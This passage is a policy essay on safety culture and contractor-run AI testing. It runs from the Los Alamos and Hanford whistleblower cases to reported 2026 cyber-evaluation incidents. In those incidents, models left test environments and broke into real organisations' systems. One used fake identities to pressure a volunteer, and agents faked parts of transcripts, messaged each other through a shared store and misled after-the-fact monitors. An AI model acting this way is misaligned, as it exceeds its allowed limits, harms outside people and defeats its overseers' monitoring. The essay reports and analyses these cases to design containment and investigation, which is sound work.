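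*Los Alamos Report for Week Ending January 10, 2014* (Davis, Verhaagen and Plaue, 2014) summarised the laboratory's own analysis for the Safety Board. The analysis listed 22 contributing causes, among them that staff did not use internal assessments to find problems and that managers favoured quick, easy corrective actions. The laboratory completed an improvement plan in 2015 and issued another in 2017 with many of the same actions. In February 2021, under a new operator, workers again exceeded a limit on nuclear material in the same building, according to the Los Alamos Reporter.

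### Walter Tamosaitis and the Hanford waste plant

The specialists at Los Alamos could at least choose to leave, but at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state, managers removed an engineer who had objected to a deadline.

Hanford stores about 53 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks, and the Department of Energy is building a plant to turn it into glass. Bechtel was the main contractor. Walter Tamosaitis, who worked for a subcontractor owned by URS, led a study of the plant's technical problems. By October 2009, his team had resolved 27 of the 28 problems. The remaining one was whether the plant could keep the waste properly mixed. He feared that poor mixing would let explosive hydrogen build up, or let enough plutonium collect to start a nuclear chain reaction.

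Tamosaitis wanted until September 2010 to solve the problem, but Bechtel wanted it closed by June. According to *Tamosaitis v. URS, Inc* (Berzon, 2014), a federal appeals court opinion that took its background from his complaint, missing the June deadline would have endangered a $6 million fee. Bechtel declared the problem solved. On 1 July Tamosaitis brought a list of about 50 concerns to a project meeting, and the next day he was off the project. URS moved him to a basement office and gave him no meaningful work.

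He wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents before issuing Recommendation 2011-1, *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011). The Board did not decide whether his removal was retaliation, and it found that the project already knew about the technical issues in his letter and was tracking them. But staff had concluded from his removal that managers would deal harshly with people who questioned them. Several witnesses testified that raising a safety issue that added cost or delay would hurt their careers.

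The Board also found that people had stopped passing on information. In 2009 Bechtel studied how fast radioactive particles would settle out of the air after an accident and got 0.1 to 0.3 centimetres per second. The project kept using the department's default figure of 1.0. Particles that settle more slowly stay in the air longer, so the default could understate the danger to people off the site. Two senior federal officials testified that nobody had shared the study with them.

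The sponsor also behaved badly. At a public hearing in October 2010, a nuclear safety expert declined to defend the default figure. Top department managers rebuked the expert at a meeting afterwards, as several witnesses confirmed.

### The department's response and the lawsuit

The deputy secretary told Hanford staff that the department's reply would identify inaccuracies in the Board's report, according to the public radio station KNKX. On 30 June 2011 the department accepted the recommendation but rejected the findings behind it, as Winokur (2011) noted in his answer. The department was entitled to dispute facts, but the Board had just found that managers did not welcome dissenting opinions, and employees would have read the reply with that in mind.

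The department adopted an improvement plan that December. The Board closed the recommendation in July 2019, eight years after issuing it, because it judged that the department had dealt with the underlying causes (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2019).

Events gave considerable support to the technical concerns. Department officials concluded that the plant's design did not meet federal safety standards, and the Energy Secretary halted construction of two of its main buildings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hanford nuclear weapons site whistle-blower wins $4.1-million settlement* (2015). The Secretary met Tamosaitis in 2013 and criticised Hanford's safety culture. A few months later URS fired Tamosaitis, who had worked for the company for 44 years.

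Tamosaitis had filed a complaint with the Labor Department in July 2010 under the Energy Reorganization Act, which protects nuclear workers who report safety violations. The Act lets an employee go to federal court if the department has not decided within a year. A district court rejected his case, partly because it thought Bechtel alone was responsible for his removal. In November 2014 the appeals court revived it against the URS subsidiary. Berzon wrote that Tamosaitis had enough evidence for a trial on whether his objections had contributed to how the company treated him, and that he had a constitutional right to a jury. But Tamosaitis could not sue the Department of Energy, because he had added it to his complaint less than a year before going to court.

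In August 2015 AECOM, which had bought URS, settled without a trial for $4.1 million and denied any retaliation. No court ever ruled on whether retaliation had occurred.

### Measuring a safety culture

The Department of Energy had reviewed Hanford's safety culture before the Board finished its investigation. The Department's reviewers found that some staff feared retaliation but most did not, and they judged Bechtel's formal processes for raising concerns generally effective. The Board found that staff seldom used those processes and that some did not trust them. The Board also found that managers had escorted employees to their interviews with the reviewers.

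Interviews can still identify a troubled site before an accident. Scientific American's *Nuclear Weapons Site Alarms Shut Off, Scientists Inhale Uranium* says that in August 2013 the department's safety office reported that workers at the Nevada nuclear site feared retaliation, and confirmed two cases. The following spring, staff there were rushing through a backlog of experiments with a machine that produces bursts of radiation. The bursts kept setting off alarms, so staff switched the alarms off, which also shut down the ventilation. The department eventually found that 31 people had inhaled small doses of uranium. Nobody has shown that a frightened worker noticed the danger and kept quiet, but the interviews had revealed the fear of retaliation months earlier.

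Anonymous surveys reach more people than interviews and are cheap to repeat, but an average can hide a problem in an important group. Suppose 54 of a facility's 60 staff say they would feel safe stopping a test. If the other six are the network engineers, the reassuring score of 90 percent hides the fact that no one on that team said this. An operator could report results by team, although people in a team of six may doubt that their answers are anonymous. If the survey score affects the operator's fee, managers will also have a reason to coach staff on their answers.

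Near-miss counts are easy to misread because they depend on both how many near misses happen and what share of them staff report. A facility with 40 near misses and a reporting rate of 25 percent records 10. If near misses fall to 30 and staff report 60 percent of them, the count rises to 18 even though the facility is safer.

The Los Alamos figures show the same difficulty. The Board's staff counted 15 violations of criticality limits in the plutonium facility in all of 2012 and another 15 in the first half of 2013. The department later counted 38 for fiscal 2013 (Jacobson, 2014, *DOE Report Outlines Criticality Safety Shortfalls*), but that year included three months after the halt, when everyone was looking harder. Knowing who found the violations is more useful. Of the 15 in early 2013, federal officials found five and the Board's staff found one, so outsiders found 40 percent despite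 spending far less time in the building than the workers.

Watching people work can mislead, because they may follow rules more carefully when observed. On 16 August 2017 the Board's staff watched a Los Alamos crew cast plutonium and check the posted limits correctly. The next day the same crew skipped a required checklist and put too much plutonium in a glove box. In a later improvement plan, the operator still cited more than 20 readiness reviews as evidence of "a significant culture change", although those reviews showed that the crews knew the rules, not that they followed them when nobody was watching.

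Two other measures, how long managers take to act on bad news and who resigns, are harder to manipulate. In August 2010 the Hanford project received a report that undermined its assumption that a criticality accident could not happen there, and nobody acted on it until February 2011. At Los Alamos, a sponsor that had spoken privately with each departing specialist would have understood the problem long before the building closed.

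### The Fort Detrick closure

A sponsor can also cite safety culture as its reason for closing a laboratory. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health halted research at its Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where contractor staff worked on some of the most dangerous viruses. The agency said personnel problems among the contract staff had compromised the facility's safety culture.

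The halt and the official explanation for it are established, but what the staff did, and whether it justified stopping all the research, is open to dispute. An anonymous official told reporters that one worker had damaged another's protective equipment. An anonymous allegation is not enough to establish that this happened, and if it did, it was closer to sabotage than to a weak safety culture. A sponsor that halts a facility's work over staff conduct should publish a short account of the evidence, with names removed. Otherwise the remaining staff cannot tell whether the work was stopped because someone caused a danger or because someone reported one.

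### What the law protects

Employees of US government contractors have several overlapping protections. The Energy Reorganization Act covers nuclear work. A Department of Energy regulation, 10 CFR Part 708, lets employees of the department's contractors complain to the department about retaliation, generally within 90 days, and protects some refusals to do dangerous work. Neither would apply to an AI testing facility under the Commerce Department.

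Staff at a contractor-run AI testing facility would rely mainly on 41 USC 4712, a law that covers most federal contractors. It forbids employers from punishing someone for disclosing a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, a violation of law related to the contract, or gross mismanagement. The employee has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who investigates. If the agency denies relief or does not act within 210 days, the employee can sue and request a jury trial.

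The law has gaps that matter for AI testing:

- It protects disclosures to particular people, such as members of Congress, inspectors general, federal contract officials and the employer's own investigators. It does not cover going to a journalist.
- It excludes contractors' disclosures about the activities of intelligence agencies. A tester working on a classified evaluation for the National Security Agency might therefore have much less protection than a colleague at the next desk.
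- A disagreement about measurement may not qualify. An evaluator who thinks the team stopped testing too early may be right without being able to point to a specific danger or a broken law.

There is little evidence on whether such laws work, and most of it is discouraging. Tamosaitis waited five years for his settlement. Shelly Doss, an environmental specialist at Hanford, lost her job in 2011 after reporting violations. In 2014 the Labor Department ordered her reinstatement and awarded her $30,000 for distress and the company's disregard of her rights. These cases became public, but nobody can count the managers who decided not to retaliate because they feared a lawsuit. Still, Part 708 already applied at Hanford when URS removed Tamosaitis, and the Board found no sign that the company's personnel department had considered how his removal would affect that protection.

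The law firm Pillsbury concluded from the Tamosaitis ruling that an employer cannot defend retaliation by saying it only did what its customer wanted. An AI developer could put a facility operator in a similar position by asking it to take a troublesome evaluator off a project.

### Who may halt an AI test

In AI testing, the deadline is usually the model's release date. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Thursday. On Tuesday, a junior evaluator notices that the model's score on a set of dangerous chemistry questions jumped after a routine change to the prompts, and she thinks another week of work would raise it further. Her manager has promised the report for Wednesday. She could easily say nothing, because there is no visible emergency and nobody could ever prove what the extra week would have found.

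Any employee of the operator should be able to halt a test, just as the sponsor's engineers can. The developer's staff should be able to ask for a halt but not overrule one. The halt rule should specify what stops. The procedure at Los Alamos required workers to pause but did not make clear whether that applied to one part of a glove box, the whole box or the room. An AI facility could define a halt as stopping the model and every other test on the same network, while leaving the logs untouched.

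Staff also need to know how to stop work safely. A former NNSA safety chief described an operator who saw nuclear material going critical in a stirring machine and switched off the stirrer, which made things worse. Each test plan should include a shutdown procedure, and the team should practise it about once a month, sometimes with the most junior person in charge.

The operator's safety officer and one of the sponsor's engineers should both have to agree before halted work restarts. Neither should be responsible for the schedule, and they should record their reason in a few sentences. The report's deadline should move by the length of the halt, as it would if one of the sponsor's engineers had called the halt.

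A sponsor should worry more about a facility where staff never halt a test than about one where nervous staff sometimes halt tests unnecessarily. Suppose a facility runs 50 tests a year and staff halt ten of them, for an average of four hours each. If nine of the ten halts are false alarms, they delay testing by a total of 36 hours a year.

The junior evaluator's concern is whether the testing was thorough enough, which halting a test does not address. She should be able to ask for more time, and the lead evaluator should have to answer in writing before the report goes out. If the sponsor still wants the report on Wednesday, the first page should say that the team had not finished testing.

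### How a dissenting view enters the report

The lead evaluator should send the draft risk finding to everyone who worked on the test at least three working days before it leaves the facility. Anyone who disagrees could write a dissent of up to two pages, and the lead would have to respond in the same document. The dissent and response would go to the sponsor and the developer with the report. The report's summary would mention the disagreement, so a minister who reads only one page still learns of it. Managers could remove classified details or a developer's secrets from the dissent but could not otherwise edit it.

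A dissent should not block the report. If it did, one stubborn evaluator could delay every finding, and colleagues would start pressing people not to dissent. A developer that dislikes a finding will quote the dissent against it, but that seems worth accepting, since the sponsor is paying for the evaluators' judgement and should know when they disagree. The operator should also count dissents. If 40 reports in a row contain none, either the evaluators agree unusually often or they have stopped using the procedure, as happened at Hanford.

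### A reporting route around the managers

Some concerns will be about the managers. Hanford had a federal office for employees' concerns, but a safety expert testified that employees did not use it because they believed its staff would "bury issues". The sponsor can also want a quick result, so workers should be able to report to someone outside both the operator's management and the sponsor's office.

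The outside board proposed earlier for overseeing the sponsor would be a better place to send such reports. At least one member or employee of the board would need clearance to read classified material and developers' secrets. Every staff confidentiality agreement should state that staff may take such material to that person. The board should acknowledge a report within two working days, or within one if the model's release is less than a week away. It should be able to require the operator to note on the risk finding that a concern is under review.

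Anonymity will not protect people much, because if four evaluators ran a test and one reports a problem with it, managers can probably guess who it was. The contract should therefore bar the operator from dismissing, demoting or reassigning anyone within a year after they raise a concern unless the board has first heard from both sides. In an emergency, such as suspected theft of a model, the operator could suspend someone on full pay but would have to explain the decision to the board within two days.

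The board should also contact each person six and twelve months after they report a concern and ask what work they are doing. Tamosaitis kept his job with URS for three years after his removal from the project, so a check for dismissals alone would have missed his move to a basement office.

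## Containing dangerous tests and investigating incidents

Staff are most likely to need to halt tests in which the model's protections are off. Developers normally release a model with classifiers, which are filters that read the model's inputs and outputs and block requests for things like malware. For a cyber evaluation, the developer turns the classifiers off for the tester, because a refusal would reveal little about what the model can do.

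The usual cyber test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Some testers connect the simulation to the internet because real attackers download tools and look things up. Irregular, a private company that tests unreleased models for several leading developers, defends such access in *Addressing Recent Incidents* as sometimes critical to a realistic test.

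A tester may therefore be running a skilled model that has no filter, has been told to attack, and can reach computers outside the test. Any one run will probably go as planned, but testers do thousands of them. Irregular says incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If the true rate were one in 20,000, a facility that ran 5,000 simulations on each of ten models would have about a 92 percent chance of at least one incident.

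### The open network at Irregular

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

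All six runs used a test environment built by Irregular. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and reported that neither had known about the open connection. In one incident, a model got into a real company's database because the company shared its name with the fictional target. In another, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 outside systems.

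The search began on Thursday 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By Friday it had identified the three incidents, and on Monday it contacted Irregular and the three organisations. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. The earliest incident happened in April and had gone undetected for about three months. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular told it on 29 July about a similar incident involving OpenAI's models.

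In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while assembling transcripts (step-by-step records of each run) for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The July search had relied on an AI agent and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used its own model to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but Anthropic carried it out only because it had to show its records to METR.

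Either company could have caught the open connection. Anthropic said the missed chances included testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the run, and reading them more thoroughly afterwards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had spent the spring strengthening its security and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it said it had overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially those run by outside companies.

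Irregular missed the problem for several reasons. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of runs. Break-in attempts are expected in a hacking test, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything in the logs. The harmful steps also tended to come late, often hundreds of turns into a run. Irregular's engineers had checked whether the fictional company's name was in use, but they missed an obscure website.

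The two companies' accounts still do not quite match. Irregular traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic reported that each of its three July incidents came from a different scenario. This may be because Irregular's account focuses on the scenario with the clashing name. Outsiders cannot tell from the two accounts how many of Irregular's test environments were open to the internet.

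### AISI's incident

AISI, which tests AI for the British government, had an incident in the same week with its own staff in charge. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cyber challenge, using seven models. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test, against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

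In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a real volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that the models could download tools. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation itself, but on the morning of 28 July its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. By then, the models had been acting outside the test since 25 July.

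AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. It had a recent reason to do so, because a study it published on 21 July had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but in both cases the model departs from the route the tester intended.

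AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. It resumed most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), after making three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reconsidered how it designs tests and their environments. Open internet access had been standard in AISI's cyber tests but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

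### Why ownership does not explain the failures

| | Irregular's tests for Anthropic | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | A private contractor | Government staff |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Main missed check | Whether the network was really sealed | Whether open access was still safe with newer models |
| Monitoring | Mostly a sample of transcripts, after the run | General security monitoring only |
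| Who noticed | Anthropic, when it searched old records | AISI's security team |
| Time before anyone noticed | About three months for the April incident, seven for January | Up to three days |

A contractor, a government body and OpenAI all failed within a few months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI ran itself. Changing who owns or runs a facility would therefore not have been enough to prevent these incidents.

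The raw rates are a poor guide to who was more careful. Models went out of bounds in 8 percent of AISI's runs, compared with about one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic searched in July. But AISI's 122 runs all involved one hard challenge with open internet access, and 43 of them used Mythos 5, the model that misbehaved most. Anthropic's figure came from a much larger collection of cyber tests.

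The causes overlap considerably. In both places, the filters were off and nobody was watching closely enough to step in. Some models also could not finish their task in the intended way. In Irregular's environment, some could not reach the simulated target and looked for another. At AISI, a faulty prompt sometimes made the challenge appear unsolvable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) similarly found that the agents at OpenAI that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. Broken tasks explain only part of this, because at AISI a model sometimes went out of bounds even when it had the instructions it needed.

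The main difference is that AISI's decision had gone out of date, whereas Anthropic and Irregular never agreed on one. Contracting out the test created that gap, much as dividing the guards and the cameras between two companies did at the Y-12 weapons plant. Each test at a contractor-run public facility would involve a sponsor, an operator and a developer, so there would be more opportunities for this kind of misunderstanding.

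The contractor case also took much longer to discover. This may be partly because Anthropic's own security staff were not running the network. Luck also helped AISI discover its case sooner, because one of the models there happened to use an anonymity service that set off an alarm. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

### A procedure for containing a dangerous test

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices that include a sealed network by default, a check before each evaluation and live monitoring. These are good rules, but a public facility should not depend on a developer to write them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. That makes a developer's conditions hard for AISI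 to refuse. The sponsor should put a minimum standard in the operator's contract, and a developer could then ask for stricter terms but not looser ones.

| Step | Sponsor | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hazard review | Approves any internet access | Writes the review | Reports how the model has behaved in earlier tests |
| Named owner for each barrier | Checks that no barrier lacks an owner | Names one employee per barrier | Names an owner for the connection to its model |
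| Joint isolation check | Provides an outside server and sends an engineer | Runs the check and signs the result | Takes part and signs the result |
| Live monitoring | Receives alerts and network records directly | Watches every run | Watches requests to its model |
| Stop rule | Can stop any run | Sets the automatic stop and can stop any run | Can ask for a stop but cannot overrule one |
| Notice to those affected | Takes over if the operator is late | Contacts victims, the sponsor and other developers | Helps to trace what the model did |
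| Renewed review | Sets the events that require one | Repeats the review | Reports any change to the model |

The hazard review can be two or three pages long. For a test of whether a model could break into a medium-sized company's network, the review should list which safeguards are off, what the model could damage if it got out, and what would end the run. If the model needs internet access, the review should also explain why. AISI's models needed it to download tools, but an operator could often copy the tools into the sealed network beforehand.

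METR found that OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages through a shared software store. Each test run should have its own copy of the tools, so that a model cannot change the tools anyone else uses.

A sealed test may understate what a model can do, because a real attacker would have internet access. The facility can reduce this problem by running the sealed test first. If the model breaks into the simulated company without outside help, the sponsor knows the model is dangerous, and a test with internet access would add little. If the model fails and the sponsor still needs to know whether internet access would change the result, the operator can propose a second test that allows connections to a short list of approved addresses. The sponsor should decide whether to run it, because people outside the facility would be harmed if it went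 wrong.

Before any run, someone should complete the task by the intended route. This takes time, but it would catch the dead ends that preceded all three incidents. The prompt should also state what the model may and may not attack. Anthropic recommends giving the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. If that claim is false, as it was at Irregular, the model has a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The operator should still not count an instruction as a barrier, because it works only if the model obeys.

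Each barrier needs one named owner. Naming "the security team" is not specific enough, because each member can assume that another has checked the firewall. The owner should have a deputy and enough time for the job, and should have to sign for the barrier again after any change to it.

Shortly before the run, an engineer from each of the three parties should check the network's isolation together. From inside the test network, they try every route they can think of to reach a server that the sponsor has set up outside. The check passes only if every attempt fails and the alarm goes off. All three engineers then sign the same sentence, such as "This network has no connection to the internet except the link to the model." Anthropic and Irregular would probably have discovered their misunderstanding if they had needed to agree on that sentence. An hour-long check would use about 2 percent of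 a 48-hour turnaround.

Anthropic also wants testers to let the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. This may reveal weaknesses that engineers would miss, but the test is itself dangerous, so it should come after the ordinary check.

Live monitoring should start with the network. Suppose one run in 10,000 reaches a real system, and an automated reviewer wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless runs. Staff would have to investigate about 100 false alarms to find the one real incident. In a sealed network, staff can use a simpler rule and treat any connection to an unapproved address as an alarm, whatever the model was trying to do.

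The operator should also monitor what the model writes and does, without taking its explanations at face value. When Anthropic tested some new monitors on its old transcripts, those that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as true. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour.

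An unapproved connection should stop the run automatically, without waiting for anyone to use the stop-work authority that staff and the sponsor's engineers already have. Anthropic's incidents came from runs that each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work by the model, so a nightly log review could catch a problem far too late. The automatic stop should cut the network connection first and then work the same way as a halt called by staff. Other tests on the network should stay stopped until staff know whether they have the same fault.

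The operator should tell the sponsor immediately and contact anyone affected within 24 hours, even if it knows only that a model may have entered their systems. It should give the same notice to every developer that uses the environment. AISI detected its incident on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August that an OpenAI model was among those involved. AISI was still investigating, but a one-paragraph warning can be sent before an investigation is finished. Confidentiality agreements should explicitly allow these warnings. Irregular timed its public account to follow its customers' statements, which is understandable for a company that depends on those customers but would be wrong for a public facility.

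A hazard review should expire after three months, or sooner if there is a new model, a longer run, an extra tool or a change to the network. The operator should also repeat simple checks before every run, because someone can register a fictional company's name as a real website at any time.

Newer models are not reliably safer. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two later models took seriously harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, versus about 80 percent for Mythos 5. But in September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An operator that assumed steady improvement would have relaxed its precautions before testing GPT-6 Astra.

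### Blame and evidence after an incident

An investigation should follow the same policy as everyday reporting, with no punishment for honest mistakes but discipline for anyone who knowingly broke the rules.

Anthropic described its own review as a "blameless postmortem", a method common among software companies. Investigators assume that people acted sensibly on what they knew, and look for what made the mistake possible. Suppose an engineer leaves a test network online because the setup form has no question about internet access. Dismissing her would leave the form unchanged and teach her successor to keep quiet about mistakes, whereas adding the question would make the next engineer less likely to repeat the error.

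A blameless inquiry can also end without establishing who was responsible for what. "Misunderstanding" describes what happened between Anthropic and Irregular, but not whose job it was to prevent it. Investigators can identify who was responsible without recommending punishment. They might find, for example, that the operator's network lead was supposed to test the isolation but had only two days to prepare 5,000 runs.

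The facility should investigate the causes of an incident separately from any staff misconduct. The inquiry into causes should not give staff statements to managers for use in discipline. If its investigators see signs that someone falsified a check or deleted a log, they should refer the question to a separate conduct investigation, which would have to gather its own evidence. Some guilty people may escape punishment as a result, but learning how the failure happened seems more important, particularly since the sponsor can still reduce the operator's fee if the operator ignored a required precaution.

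Neither process should treat a decision made by leadership as an individual's error. AISI routinely allowed open internet access in its cyber testing, so punishing whoever configured that run would have made no sense. If the sponsor approved the access, its officials should not run the inquiry. Whenever a model reaches real people or systems, the outside board proposed earlier to oversee the sponsor should appoint the investigators.

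Investigators also need the evidence to be preserved during the first few hours, when everyone is trying to stop the damage. The operator should save the transcripts, network logs, prompts, machine settings and alarms, and the messages in which the parties agreed how to set up the test. It should send copies to the sponsor the same day.

Investigators need more than transcripts, because a model can interfere with them. In the OpenAI case, METR found that agents had faked small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Network records kept in a system the model cannot reach provide an independent check.

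The developer should also preserve the exact version of the model. In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends). It based this judgment largely on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. For its September assessment, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the signs that the internet was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous.

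Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and admitted that its claims about what they believed had been too strong. The same experiments weakened another encouraging result, that one model had stopped its attack when it realised its target was real. In most of the repeats, it carried on. A facility that published only its first explanation would have got both points wrong, so the sponsor should ask for basic facts within days and treat early explanations as provisional.

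### What METR's reviews have covered

METR's review of the Hugging Face incident is the most detailed outside investigation so far. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back when they raised questions about the data. They received more than a thousand transcripts. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

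The terms still favoured OpenAI. It chose the range of dates and could remove any non-public information, apart from a general description of the terms. METR reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, earlier incidents in training, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. METR could therefore explain a great deal about what the agents did, but much less about who should have stopped them.

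METR also felt pressure to stay on good terms with developers, because a harsh review might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this had affected some judgements during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. The pressure does not make the findings wrong, but a sponsor should note that METR felt it even without a fee.

Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of its four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. But Anthropic first mentioned the planned review on 30 July and did not announce a signed agreement until 9 September. AISI also intended to bring in METR, and in August the two were still working out the scope.

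METR does not appear to have published findings on Anthropic's incidents or AISI's as of early December 2026. AISI and Anthropic each published a study of the AISI incident on 23 October. Anthropic called AISI's study "independent", which was fair in that Anthropic did not write it, but AISI had designed and run the test.

METR has published other work on Anthropic in the meantime, under considerably different terms. Anthropic could veto publication of a short review of part of an August risk report, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It did not veto or remove anything, and METR expected different terms in future. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but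 METR could tell readers this and describe what was missing. Neither review was about the testing incidents, but both show why readers need to know the terms before relying on the conclusions.

METR also says a full investigation should establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether the models deceived people or colluded, whether training caused the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would work, The Decoder reported. METR expects this to take weeks or months, so by its standard the six days at OpenAI were only a start. It expects narrower inquiries to provide the basic facts sooner.

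Investigators at a public testing facility should also find out who approved the internet access, who was meant to check the isolation, what warnings they had, and whether the schedule left them time to act. An AI specialist may be good at analysing a model's behaviour but have no experience investigating people and organisations, so the team should include someone who has investigated accidents in aviation, chemicals or nuclear work.

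The sponsor should settle the terms of any incident investigation before the first dangerous test, so that investigators can start within days. The investigators should choose what period to examine and what questions to ask, and have access to the staff, the records and the model. The legislature could pay for them through the outside board's budget. A developer could ask them to remove a trade secret from the report, or a detail that would help an attacker, but they should be able to explain what kind of evidence is missing and whether it affected their conclusions. They should return six months later and test the repaired barriers themselves.

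## Keeping money and model access from bending the results

A public testing facility could face the same pressure as METR to stay on good terms with developers every time it tests a model. It needs developers to hand over their models, and some of its staff will hope to work for those developers later.

### How testers come to depend on developers

Payment is the most obvious tie between testers and AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many organisations that assess AI are small, so they can easily become dependent on the companies they assess. A tester with four clients that pay equally loses a quarter of its income if one takes offence and leaves.

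Letting developers choose their tester can bias the results even when every tester charges the same. If one of three firms is known for mild findings, developers will hire it, and the other two will see that milder findings attract clients. The White House has just accepted an arrangement in which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will hire safety auditors themselves by the end of December. The companies' pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

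Auditors have objected to the lack of rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Both pieces come from people in the audit business, who might gain from rules that kept out cheaper rivals, but evidence from India supports their concern about price.

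The hope of a future contract can influence a tester before anyone has offered one. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

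Scale AI built the DualChem chemistry test with CAISSI and also builds testing tools for private companies, so it has reasons to please both the agency and the developers. There is no sign that its other business affected DualChem. Its head of policy told FedScoop that Scale could "easily" build more such tests in any field the government cares about, but he also thought the government should analyse the results itself.

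Staff can also hope for future work at a developer, and this can affect them even if no one there has mentioned a job. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 and could earn $1 million at a developer. If she thinks a harsh finding would cut her chance of getting that job by five percentage points, the finding lowers her expected pay by $40,000 for each year she would have worked there.

Finally, a developer can stop sharing its models. A tester could refuse every dollar from industry and still depend on developers in this way.

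### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make testers more independent comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study chose and paid the private firm that audited it. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent their readings to the plant and the state pollution board.

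The system had strict safeguards on paper. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could disqualify an auditor who filed false readings. But plants and auditors said that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that reported a payment had paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. The board thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

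Duflo and her three co-authors worked with the board to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They assigned plants at random, 233 to the new rules and 240 to the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
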